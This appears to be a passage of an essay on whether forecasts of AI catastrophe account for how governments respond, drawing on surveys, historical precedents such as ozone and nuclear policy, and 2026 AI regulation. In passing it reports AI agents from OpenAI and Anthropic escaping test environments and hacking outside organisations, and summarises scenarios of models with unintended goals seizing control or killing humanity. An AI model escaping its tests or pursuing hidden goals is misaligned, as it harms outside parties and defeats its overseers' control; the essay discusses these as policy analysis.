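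Despite these results, expectations about society's response may still contribute to the disagreement, because the questions ended in 2030 while the forecasts of catastrophe ran to 2100. The Forecasting Research Institute lists how adequately society will respond as one of four main sources of long-term disagreement, but doesn't say how much each contributes. The response can't plausibly explain the whole gap. If the two groups agreed about everything else, the sceptics would have to expect institutions to prevent 99.4 per cent of the harm that the concerned group still expected.

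Part of the disagreement about society's response may be about how fast AI will advance. The median sceptic expected AI to displace humans as the main force shaping the future in 2450, while the median concerned participant expected this in 2045. On the sceptics' timetable, governments would have about four more centuries to act.

Six people in the concerned group lowered their estimates during the project, and three of them cited the reaction of governments and the public after OpenAI released GPT-4. One went from 60 to 30 per cent, partly for this reason, another from 25 to 20, and the third from 21 to 18. These three people's cuts account for about three quarters of the group's total decrease. The third admitted that regulation hadn't really been part of the original estimate. Others who publish a single number may also have overlooked society's response.

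### Estimates from 2025 and 2026

Some recent surveys deliberately leave out part of society's response. For *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, Kestin and Soares (2026) surveyed the audience at a talk Soares gave at Harvard in March 2026 about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, his book with Eliezer Yudkowsky. They asked for the probability that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent loss of power, and told people to assume that AI companies would proceed "largely unimpeded by external intervention". Among the 89 people who answered both before and after the talk, the median rose from the 40–60 per cent range to the 60–80 per cent range.

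In 2023, Katja Grace and her colleagues asked 1,321 AI researchers the same question without that assumption, and the median answer was 5 per cent. Kestin and Soares acknowledge that the added sentence may have raised their figures. Their figures may also be higher because the audience had chosen to attend a talk with an alarming title, and because AI had progressed since 2023. They could have measured the effect of the sentence by showing it to only half the audience.

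Their question is about a world without strong outside intervention, but it allows for safety work by the companies themselves. The answers are conditional warnings, and the condition is easily dropped. The paper's summary mentions unimpeded development in its first sentence but omits it when giving the median of 70 per cent, just as people often omit the condition from Kennedy's nuclear forecast.

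*AI 2027*, a detailed scenario published in 2025 by Daniel Kokotajlo and his colleagues, follows a fictional American company, OpenBrain, and splits into two endings. In the "race" ending, AI kills everyone with a biological weapon. In the "slowdown" ending, OpenBrain discovers that its best model has goals the company didn't intend, and shuts the model down. The US government combines the leading AI projects, outside researchers join the safety work, and the combined project builds a superintelligence that obeys a small group of company leaders and officials.

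The team describes its goal as "predictive accuracy", but it doesn't attach a probability to either ending. The two endings therefore show how much society's response could matter, but not how likely the team thinks an adequate response is. The team presents the slowdown ending as its best guess at how people could muddle through, and admits that the ending's technical assumptions are optimistic.

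*What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (2026), a sequel by AI Futures Project, changes the assumption that OpenBrain shuts down the misaligned model after discovering the problem. This assumption concerns whether a response works, since a company can notice a danger, try to act and still fail.

The same team also published *AI 2040: Plan A*, which Rodriguez and Cox describe as what the team thinks should happen instead. In it, the United States and China agree to a verified ban on runaway AI progress, and superintelligence arrives in 2040 after a decade of careful work. Like the atomic control plans of 1946, this is a proposal rather than a prediction. Axios' *First look* (2026) quotes Larsen, who supports a deal of this kind, as saying the world is on track for a "really scary status quo", which suggests he expects a much weaker response than the one he recommends.

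| Estimate or scenario | Probability of catastrophe | Assumed response |
|---|---|---|
| Carlsmith | About 5%, later over 10% | Expected |
| Persuasion tournament | 0.38% (superforecasters), 3% (AI experts) | Unstated |
| Sceptics and concerned group, 2023 | 0.12% and 20% | Expected, though one participant had first left out regulation |
| Grace and colleagues' survey | 5% | Unstated |
| Kestin and Soares | About 50% before the talk, 70% after | None, apart from the companies' own efforts |
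| *AI 2027* and its sequel | None given | Unstated, because the scenarios have no probabilities |
| *AI 2040: Plan A* | None given | Unstated, because the deal is a recommendation |

The tournament counts as unstated because its participants gave no separate figures for the response, although many of them clearly had one in mind.

### What history would have to supply

Before adjusting these figures for how institutions have behaved in the past, a reader needs to know whether they already include a response. It makes sense to reduce an estimate that assumes no response, but Carlsmith's 5 per cent already allows for one, so reducing it would count the response twice. Someone who thinks he expected too little of governments would need to change steps 4 and 5 instead.

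As an illustrative example, suppose the danger is 20 per cent if nobody responds, and a timely response would prevent 70 per cent of the harm. The risk identity then gives:

- If a timely response has a probability of 0.3, the risk is 0.20 × (1 − 0.3 × 0.7) = 15.8 per cent.
- If it has a probability of 0.8, the risk is 0.20 × (1 − 0.8 × 0.7) = 8.8 per cent.

Having much more confidence in institutions lowers the estimated risk by a little under half. Differences of this size matter for policy, but they are far smaller than the gap between 0.12 and 20 per cent.

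A historical base rate could provide either the chance that institutions act before the harm (0.3 or 0.8 in the example) or the effect of their action (70 per cent). Carlsmith's fifth step requires a narrower figure for effect, namely how often people have contained a danger that had already done enormous damage.

The past may be more informative about delay, but a delay has to be judged against the time available. The ozone treaty took thirteen years from the first paper on CFCs, and the COVID-19 vaccine took less than a year. If dangerous AI is centuries away, as the median sceptic's date implies, either delay would be short enough. Larsen wants the transition to superintelligence to take about a decade rather than one year. A response as slow as the ozone treaty would come too late for either transition, and one as fast as the vaccine would barely be in time for the one-year transition.

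## Which precedents can supply a base rate for AI

The ozone treaty took thirteen years and the first COVID-19 vaccine took less than one, so a base rate for AI depends heavily on which past cases go into it. A case is usable only if it passes three tests:

- We can observe the outcome, meaning what institutions did and how much harm followed.
- We can separate the response from the danger. If little harm followed because the danger was small, the case isn't evidence about institutions.
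- The case resembles AI in the features that affect how institutions behave. These are the speed of the danger, the number of actors who must cooperate, the commercial and military value of what they would give up, the availability of substitutes, how easily outsiders can verify compliance, and the room for error if the first response fails.

AI looks like a hard case on most of these features. Developers release stronger models every few months. Only a few companies build the most capable ones, which ought to make agreement easier, but others soon publish similar models that anyone can download. The leading companies earn billions from AI, and armed forces want it. The only real substitute for a powerful system is an equally powerful one that is safe. Inspectors could count the chips in a data centre but would struggle to find out what engineers were training on them. People can recover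 from small failures but not from a permanent loss of control.

### The five cases against the tests

| Case | Is the outcome observable? | Is the response separable from the danger? | Main resemblance to AI | Main difference from AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear weapons | Yes | Partly | Military value, rivalry between great powers | Many capable countries didn't want the bomb |
| Ozone depletion | Yes | Mostly | Few producers | Affordable substitutes |
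| Climate change | Yes | Barely | High commercial value, few early substitutes | Decades in which to react |
| Year 2000 problem | Repairs yes, harm prevented no | For repairs only | Faults that organisations must fix in their own software | Known deadline, and nobody gained from the fault |
| COVID-19 | Yes | For vaccines, but barely for restrictions | Speed | Nobody wanted the virus |

None of the five passes all three tests, but each can inform some part of a response forecast.

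Writers on AI often use nuclear weapons as a precedent. Hatz (2025), in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, reviewed 43 scholarly works that draw lessons for AI governance from nuclear history. She concludes that the analogy can supply concepts and cautionary tales and make radical proposals more respectable, even though the technologies differ greatly. These are good uses of history, but none of them provides a base rate. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) calls the Non-Proliferation Treaty and the Chemical Weapons Convention the strongest precedents for AI rules backed by inspections. They may be the best models for designing an agreement, but that doesn't establish how often governments accept one.

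The CIA's 1975 list comes closest to supplying a usable base rate. It named ten countries with both the means and the incentive to build nuclear weapons, and eight never did. But all ten were latecomers. Nobody stopped the United States or the Soviet Union, the 1946 control plan failed, and the 1968 treaty let the five existing nuclear states keep their weapons. The greatest danger from AI probably comes from whoever is ahead, and the nuclear record is less encouraging about restraining leaders than followers.

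Ozone can inform forecasts of how a weak first agreement grows stricter. DeSombre, in *The experience of the Montreal Protocol*, calls the treaty remarkable but unusual. Its negotiators dealt with a specific set of man-made chemicals that had limited uses, could settle the science more easily than on most environmental problems, and found it fairly simple to give companies a reason to switch. Whether AI is similar depends on how much harder it is to build safe systems than unsafe ones. Carlsmith gave a 40 per cent chance that safe systems would be much harder to build than unsafe ones that still look attractive. If safe systems turn out to be nearly as easy to build, developers could switch to them much as the users of CFCs switched to substitutes, and ozone would be a fair guide. If not, climate change is a better guide, because governments there had to limit something profitable before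 a cheap alternative existed. The climate record gives reasons to expect late and weak limits, but two failed forecasts are too few to supply a base rate.

COVID-19 is the most relevant precedent for timing. Governments did little in February 2020, when the danger was already visible in Wuhan, but took drastic measures within weeks once hospitals filled up. Public money also shortened vaccine development by years. A forecaster might reasonably expect governments to respond to AI in a similar way, doing little until the harm is obvious and then a great deal. The comparison is limited because people mostly wanted to avoid infection, whereas AI companies want to keep building AI.

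The Year 2000 problem is useful only for forecasting whether organisations finish technical repairs by a deadline. Anyone who ran a faulty program expected to suffer from it, and engineers knew how to fix the way programs handled dates. With AI, a company that releases an unsafe system may profit while others bear the harm, and nobody yet has a reliable way to correct a system's goals.

No case provides a figure for effect, meaning the share of harm that a response prevents. Even for COVID-19 vaccines, estimates of lives saved differ by more than a factor of five.

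### What followed earlier warning shots

Many people who work on AI policy expect a warning shot to shake governments into action. One comparison of past disasters, written with AI in mind, examined when such events led to international agreements. It covers ozone depletion, COVID-19 and two nuclear accidents, and finds that agreements were more likely where five conditions already held:

- An established body had the expertise and standing to bring governments together and draft a treaty.
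- The cause was clear.
- The harm crossed borders.
- Governments' interests were aligned well enough to overcome their rivalries.
- A technical or political remedy was ready.

In March 1979 a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. It released very little radiation, but about 140,000 people left their homes. Other countries studied the accident and changed how they trained operators, but they signed no treaty, because the harm had stayed inside the United States and American regulators could correct the faults themselves. In April 1986 a reactor at Chernobyl in Soviet Ukraine exploded, and workers at a Swedish power station detected the fallout before the Soviet government acknowledged the accident. Within five months governments had adopted two treaties, which officials at the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) helped to draft.

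Three Mile Island also had a delayed effect. The American nuclear industry responded to the accident by founding a body that inspected and compared its members' plants, and operators around the world copied the idea after Chernobyl. A forecaster who scored the response in 1980 would have missed its spread to other countries.

The two treaties that followed Chernobyl imposed few obligations, though the accident is often cited as a hopeful example. One requires governments to notify others of a nuclear accident, and the other sets out how they can help each other afterwards. Neither limits how anyone builds or runs a reactor. On the criteria used for the five cases, Chernobyl scores well on occurrence and timing but poorly on stringency. The 2011 accident at Fukushima received the same top severity rating and led only to a voluntary action plan.

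AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, published a larger collection, *Examples of Warning Signs* (2023). It lists twelve events from the history of other technologies, and rates how relevant each was to the problem that activists were trying to address and how much harm it did. It reports that ten of the twelve contributed to some change in policy or industry practice. It credits only Chernobyl and the discovery of the ozone hole with leading to treaties, and mistakenly counts the Vienna Convention among those that resulted from the ozone hole. Governments adopted that convention, the general agreement that preceded the Montreal Protocol, in March 1985, two months before the British team that discovered the hole published its findings.

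The strength of the reaction in these examples had little to do with the harm. Mad cow disease and the cloning of Dolly the sheep had little relevance to genetically modified crops, but both fed opposition to the crops that led to a lasting near-moratorium in the European Union. COVID-19 killed millions of people, but the suspicion that it escaped from a laboratory had not led to any significant change in the rules for virus research by the end of 2023. These examples suggest that governments might not respond to AI incidents in proportion to the damage, and could overreact to a harmless incident or ignore a serious one.

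Ten out of twelve isn't a success rate, because AI Impacts was collecting events that activists had used to argue for new policies, and forgotten accidents had little chance of getting on the list. The group also warns that it didn't read some of its sources thoroughly.

### Can such conditions predict anything?

The comparison of disasters uses five conditions, each present or absent, which makes 32 possible combinations, but it covers only four main cases. Almost any list of plausible conditions would fit so few cases. It is presented as a rough map rather than a predictive model, which is fair.

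Some of the conditions are also hard to judge before the outcome is known. We can tell that governments' interests were aligned on ozone because they signed a treaty, but in 1986 the European Community, Japan and the Soviet Union all opposed controls. It was also hard to tell whether remedies were available, and RAND's researchers thought in 1980 that several important uses of CFCs had no feasible alternative. A forecaster who applied the list at the time might have marked both conditions as absent and predicted failure. COVID-19 doesn't fit the list well either, because governments argued about the virus's origin and competed for vaccines but still adopted a weak agreement.

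A proper test would rate the conditions before the outcome is known. The AI incidents of July 2026, in which agents built by OpenAI and Anthropic hacked other organisations during tests, can be used this way. The cause was clear because the companies disclosed it. Better-isolated test environments could fix the immediate fault, but there was no remedy for the agents' behaviour. AI also has no equivalent of the IAEA, the harm was small and had no obvious international dimension, and the two leading AI powers are rivals. The list therefore predicts no binding treaty in the near future. That has been correct so far, but someone who predicted "no treaty" after every incident would also have been right, both here and about most of the twelve events that AI Impacts collected.

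### Why the sample misleads

People remember the five dangers because institutions eventually took them seriously or because the harm was enormous. A fairer sample would include warnings that institutions heard and neglected:

- Public health experts warned in 1925 about adding lead to petrol. The American government began to phase it out in the 1970s.
- British factory inspectors reported in 1930 that asbestos dust was scarring workers' lungs. Britain finally banned every type in 1999.
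- Alexander Fleming used his Nobel lecture of 1945 to warn that careless use of penicillin would breed resistant bacteria. Drug-resistant infections now kill more than a million people a year.

The set of precedents would also include treaties that failed quietly. The Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention in 1972 and then secretly expanded its weapons programme. The treaty provides for no inspections, which helped make this possible. That precedent may be closer to an unverified agreement on AI than anything in the ozone record. Finally, the set would need warnings that institutions ignored without any harm, such as the predictions in the 2000s that world oil production was about to peak. Ignored warnings would clearly lower an estimate of how often institutions respond adequately. Their effect on the rate of underestimation is unclear without knowing what people expected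 at the time.

The cases also influenced one another, so the five together contain less information than five unrelated cases would. Diplomats modelled the climate talks on the ozone talks, and DeSombre notes that after the ozone treaty it became common to sign a general convention first and add binding protocols later. The IAEA, whose inspectors check compliance with the Non-Proliferation Treaty, also made the quick agreements after Chernobyl possible.

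Then there is the problem that nobody would be left to record the worst failures. *Evolutionary Catastrophes and the Goldilocks Problem* (2007) illustrates this with a toy model about asteroid impacts and similar events. Let P be the probability that a catastrophe happens and Q the probability that humans survive it. Among the survivors,

probability of finding a catastrophe in their past = PQ ÷ (PQ + 1 − P)

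If P is 50 per cent and Q is 10 per cent, this comes to 0.05 ÷ 0.55, or 9 per cent. Survivors who estimated the danger from their own history would put it at less than a fifth of its true value.

Applied to institutions, the model implies that survivors could see an excellent record of handling lethal dangers even if institutions are bad at it. The effect is weak for most of the five cases, because historians would have survived a failed ozone treaty and did survive a pandemic that governments handled badly. It matters for nuclear war, and would matter for any reassurance drawn from the fact that no technology has yet destroyed civilisation.

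*How unlikely is a doomsday catastrophe?* puts an upper limit on how often cosmic catastrophes occur without relying on our own survival as evidence. It uses the ages of planets and stars and the Earth's relatively late formation. We have no comparable evidence about governments, because we have no records of other civilisations that faced dangerous technologies.

### The arithmetic of five cases

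Suppose, for the moment, that the sample were fair. Suppose also that we began by treating every possible rate of underestimation between 0 and 1 as equally likely, which statisticians call a uniform prior. If forecasters then underestimated the response in *k* of *n* cases, the average estimate of the rate is

(*k* + 1) ÷ (*n* + 2)

Underestimates outnumbered overestimates in four of the five cases. Laplace's rule of succession, which adds one to the four and two to the five, therefore estimates the rate at 5 ÷ 7, or 0.71. The true rate has a 90 per cent chance of lying between about 0.42 and 0.94, so five cases are too few to determine whether underestimates predominate somewhat less than half the time or nearly always.

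The individual forecasts scored earlier give larger samples:

| What is counted | Underestimates | Average estimate | 90 per cent interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cases with more underestimates than overestimates | 4 of 5 | 0.71 | 0.42 to 0.94 |
| All scored entries | 11 of 21 | 0.52 | 0.35 to 0.69 |
| Entries that were wrong in either direction | 11 of 15 | 0.71 | 0.52 to 0.87 |

Forecasters underestimated the response about half the time, and in about 70 per cent of the cases they got wrong. The narrower intervals are misleading because the entries aren't independent. If the 21 entries are only as informative as nine independent ones, one for each type of response in the table, the interval for all scored entries widens to roughly 0.3 to 0.75.

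The figure of 0.71 measures how often forecasters underestimated institutional responses, not how likely institutions are to respond adequately to AI. If forecasters give a 5 per cent chance to responses that in fact succeed 15 per cent of the time, they underestimate every response, but 85 per cent of the responses still fail. During the COVID-19 pandemic, for example, governments and vaccine makers did more than most forecasters expected, and about 15 million more people than usual still died in the first two years.

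Counting adequate responses directly gives too uncertain a base rate to be useful. If "adequate" means that institutions averted the disaster people had warned of, the response to ozone depletion succeeded. The response to COVID-19 failed, and so has the response to climate change by governments' own 1.5°C standard. Nobody can say how much the responses to nuclear proliferation and the Year 2000 problem achieved, so this count leaves them out. With a uniform prior, one success in three cases gives an average of 0.4 and a 90 per cent interval from 0.10 to 0.75.

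Even a well-established bias would show only the direction of a correction, not its size. In the earlier illustration, raising the chance of a timely response from 0.3 to 0.4 lowers the risk only from 15.8 to 14.4 per cent, while raising it to 0.8 lowers the risk to 8.8 per cent. The tally provides no basis for choosing between those two corrections.

### How institutions responded to AI in 2026

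More direct evidence now exists, because governments have begun to respond to AI itself. This is how things stood in early December 2026:

| Type of response | What exists | Is it binding? |
|---|---|---|
| White House accord with companies | Six signatories, with outside auditors due by 31 December | No |
| Federal vetting of new models | Review for up to a month before release | Voluntary on paper |
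| Federal statute | Three major bills, none passed | Not yet |
| State laws | California's in force, New York's and Illinois's from January 2027 | Yes |
| European Union | Powers to investigate and fine since 2 August | Yes |
| United States and China | A dialogue and an agreed channel for incidents | No |

The American government took its most forceful step before the July incidents. In April Anthropic announced a model called Mythos with unusual hacking abilities. On 2 June President Trump signed an order setting up vetting of advanced models, which Newsday reported was voluntary for developers. Ten days later the Commerce Department applied export controls to Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models, which removed them from public access. By the end of the month OpenAI was limiting the launch of its new model at the government's request.

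Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* argues that the vetting is voluntary in name only. The think tank is a longstanding critic of Trump and objects mainly to the secrecy and the lack of legal authority, but the sequence of events supports its description. In the 2023 study of sceptics and concerned people, the sceptics gave a 10 per cent chance that the United States would require testing before deployment by 2030, and the concerned group gave 80 per cent. There is still no formal requirement, but the concerned group's forecast was closer to what has happened in practice.

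In July OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken into Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. Anthropic said that its Claude model had reached the internet during tests and attacked three organisations. Members of Congress reacted strongly, particularly after current and former employees of both companies spoke publicly in September about their fears. *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* (Solender, 2026) quotes a letter from a Republican and a Democratic senator, who wrote that the attacks had "removed lingering doubts" about what such agents could do. Solender points out that crises are the most common occasions for the parties to cooperate, and cites three large laws passed after the pandemic began and rioters attacked the Capitol. Those laws dealt with infrastructure, semiconductors and guns, so the crises may have helped Congress pass laws without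 leading it to address the crises themselves.

Congress passed no AI legislation. Eleven bills cleared House committees over the summer, but none had reached the floor by mid-September (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). Two weeks later, Senate negotiations were at a standstill (Everett and Gold, 2026, *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*). Around the same time, a Republican objection blocked a separate safety bill from Senator Mark Warner (Belmore, 2026, *Warner vows to keep pushing AI safety bill after Republican objection*).

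The president was harder to predict. On 14 September he called the idea of AI taking over the world a hoax, and the next day Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026) described him as still opposed to regulation. Two weeks later he signed an accord with six companies on internal controls, audits and board oversight. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes the accord as voluntary. Someone following the news in mid-September would have correctly expected no law before the election, but might well have failed to anticipate any action from the White House. Because the accord followed both the incidents and the employees' warnings, we can't say how much each contributed.

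The accord itself set no deadlines. In December the companies agreed to form safety teams and hire auditors by the end of the month, and to have minimum internal standards by 31 January. Stan (2026) notes in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

Congress now has stronger proposals before it. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares three bills that would each create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models. The strictest, the SAFE AI Act, could also limit how fast companies increase their models' capabilities. The act has one Republican supporter, and most of its measures would take 18 months to take effect, though the commerce secretary could issue emergency orders to halt a model almost at once. None of the bills would override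 stronger state laws. California already requires the largest developers to publish their safety plans and report serious incidents, and from January New York will require reports within 72 hours. Illinois will add yearly outside audits in 2028.

The European Union has the clearest legal powers but has been slow to use them. The European Commission asked OpenAI and Anthropic for information in October, and it may open formal investigations in December or January, about five months after the first disclosure. It can fine a company up to 3 per cent of its yearly sales (Stanciuc, 2026, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*). But the AI Act exempts research, and both companies' agents escaped during tests. Lawyers were already disputing what the law covers in October (Constantin, 2026, *'AI must remain under human direction'*).

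The great powers' joint response to AI so far looks like a weaker version of the response to Chernobyl. The United States and China agreed in September to set up a channel for handling AI incidents (ABC News, *China and the US agree*, 2026). The channel resembles the duty to report nuclear accidents but isn't part of a treaty. In November, Donald Trump and Xi Jinping agreed that humans should stay involved in major military decisions made with AI. Neither side has explained how this will work, according to Udinmwen's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026).

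Institutions have responded, and parts of the American government did so within weeks. Most of the new commitments are voluntary, the binding ones mainly require disclosure, and it is too early to measure what any of them has prevented.

### Should AI risk estimates come down?

The best argument for lowering them is that officials acted before AI had caused a disaster. The Commerce Department restricted a product because of what it might do, about two months after the company announced it. After the first warning about CFCs, the United States took four years to ban them in spray cans, and governments took thirteen to agree on a treaty. Political positions on AI have also moved quickly, as the accord and the new bills show. These responses are evidence against any assumption made in 2022 or 2023 that nobody would respond until people died. Forecasts of technical work in the five cases were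 often too pessimistic and never clearly too optimistic, which is some reason to expect more from safety engineers than sceptics of the companies do.

However, many published estimates already account for an institutional response. Managing AI also seems likely to require binding agreements between rivals, and past forecasts of such agreements were not consistently too pessimistic. In earlier cases, institutions had time to correct their mistakes. Governments strengthened the ozone treaty after scientists showed that the first version would fail, and the first COVID-19 vaccine arrived after about 1.5 million people had died of the disease. Institutions would not have time to correct their mistakes after a permanent loss of control over AI.

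Warning shots could even make matters worse. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) models a race in which the winner takes nearly everything and a disaster would hurt winner and loser alike. A simplified version of the reasoning is

gain from leading = value of winning − cost of disaster × (own risk − rival's risk)

If two developers in a race are equally likely to cause a disaster, learning that a disaster would be worse than they had thought gives neither a reason to slow down. If one developer thinks that its own risk is 10 per cent and its rival's is 20, the same news gives it a stronger reason to win. Most developers probably believe they are more careful than their competitors, so a frightening incident could speed up the race.

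The model includes an exception for an incident severe enough to bring in outside penalties, such as liability, that change what the developers stand to gain. The export controls of June 2026 changed Anthropic's position in roughly this way without a severe incident. But they applied to a single American company and did not slow its Chinese competitors, so they are only a partial answer to the argument.

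How much these considerations should change a forecaster's estimate depends on what she already expected. If she expected no serious action before a catastrophe, she should lower her estimate somewhat. She has no reason to change it if she expected voluntary commitments, scattered state laws and a deadlocked Congress, since that is roughly what has happened.
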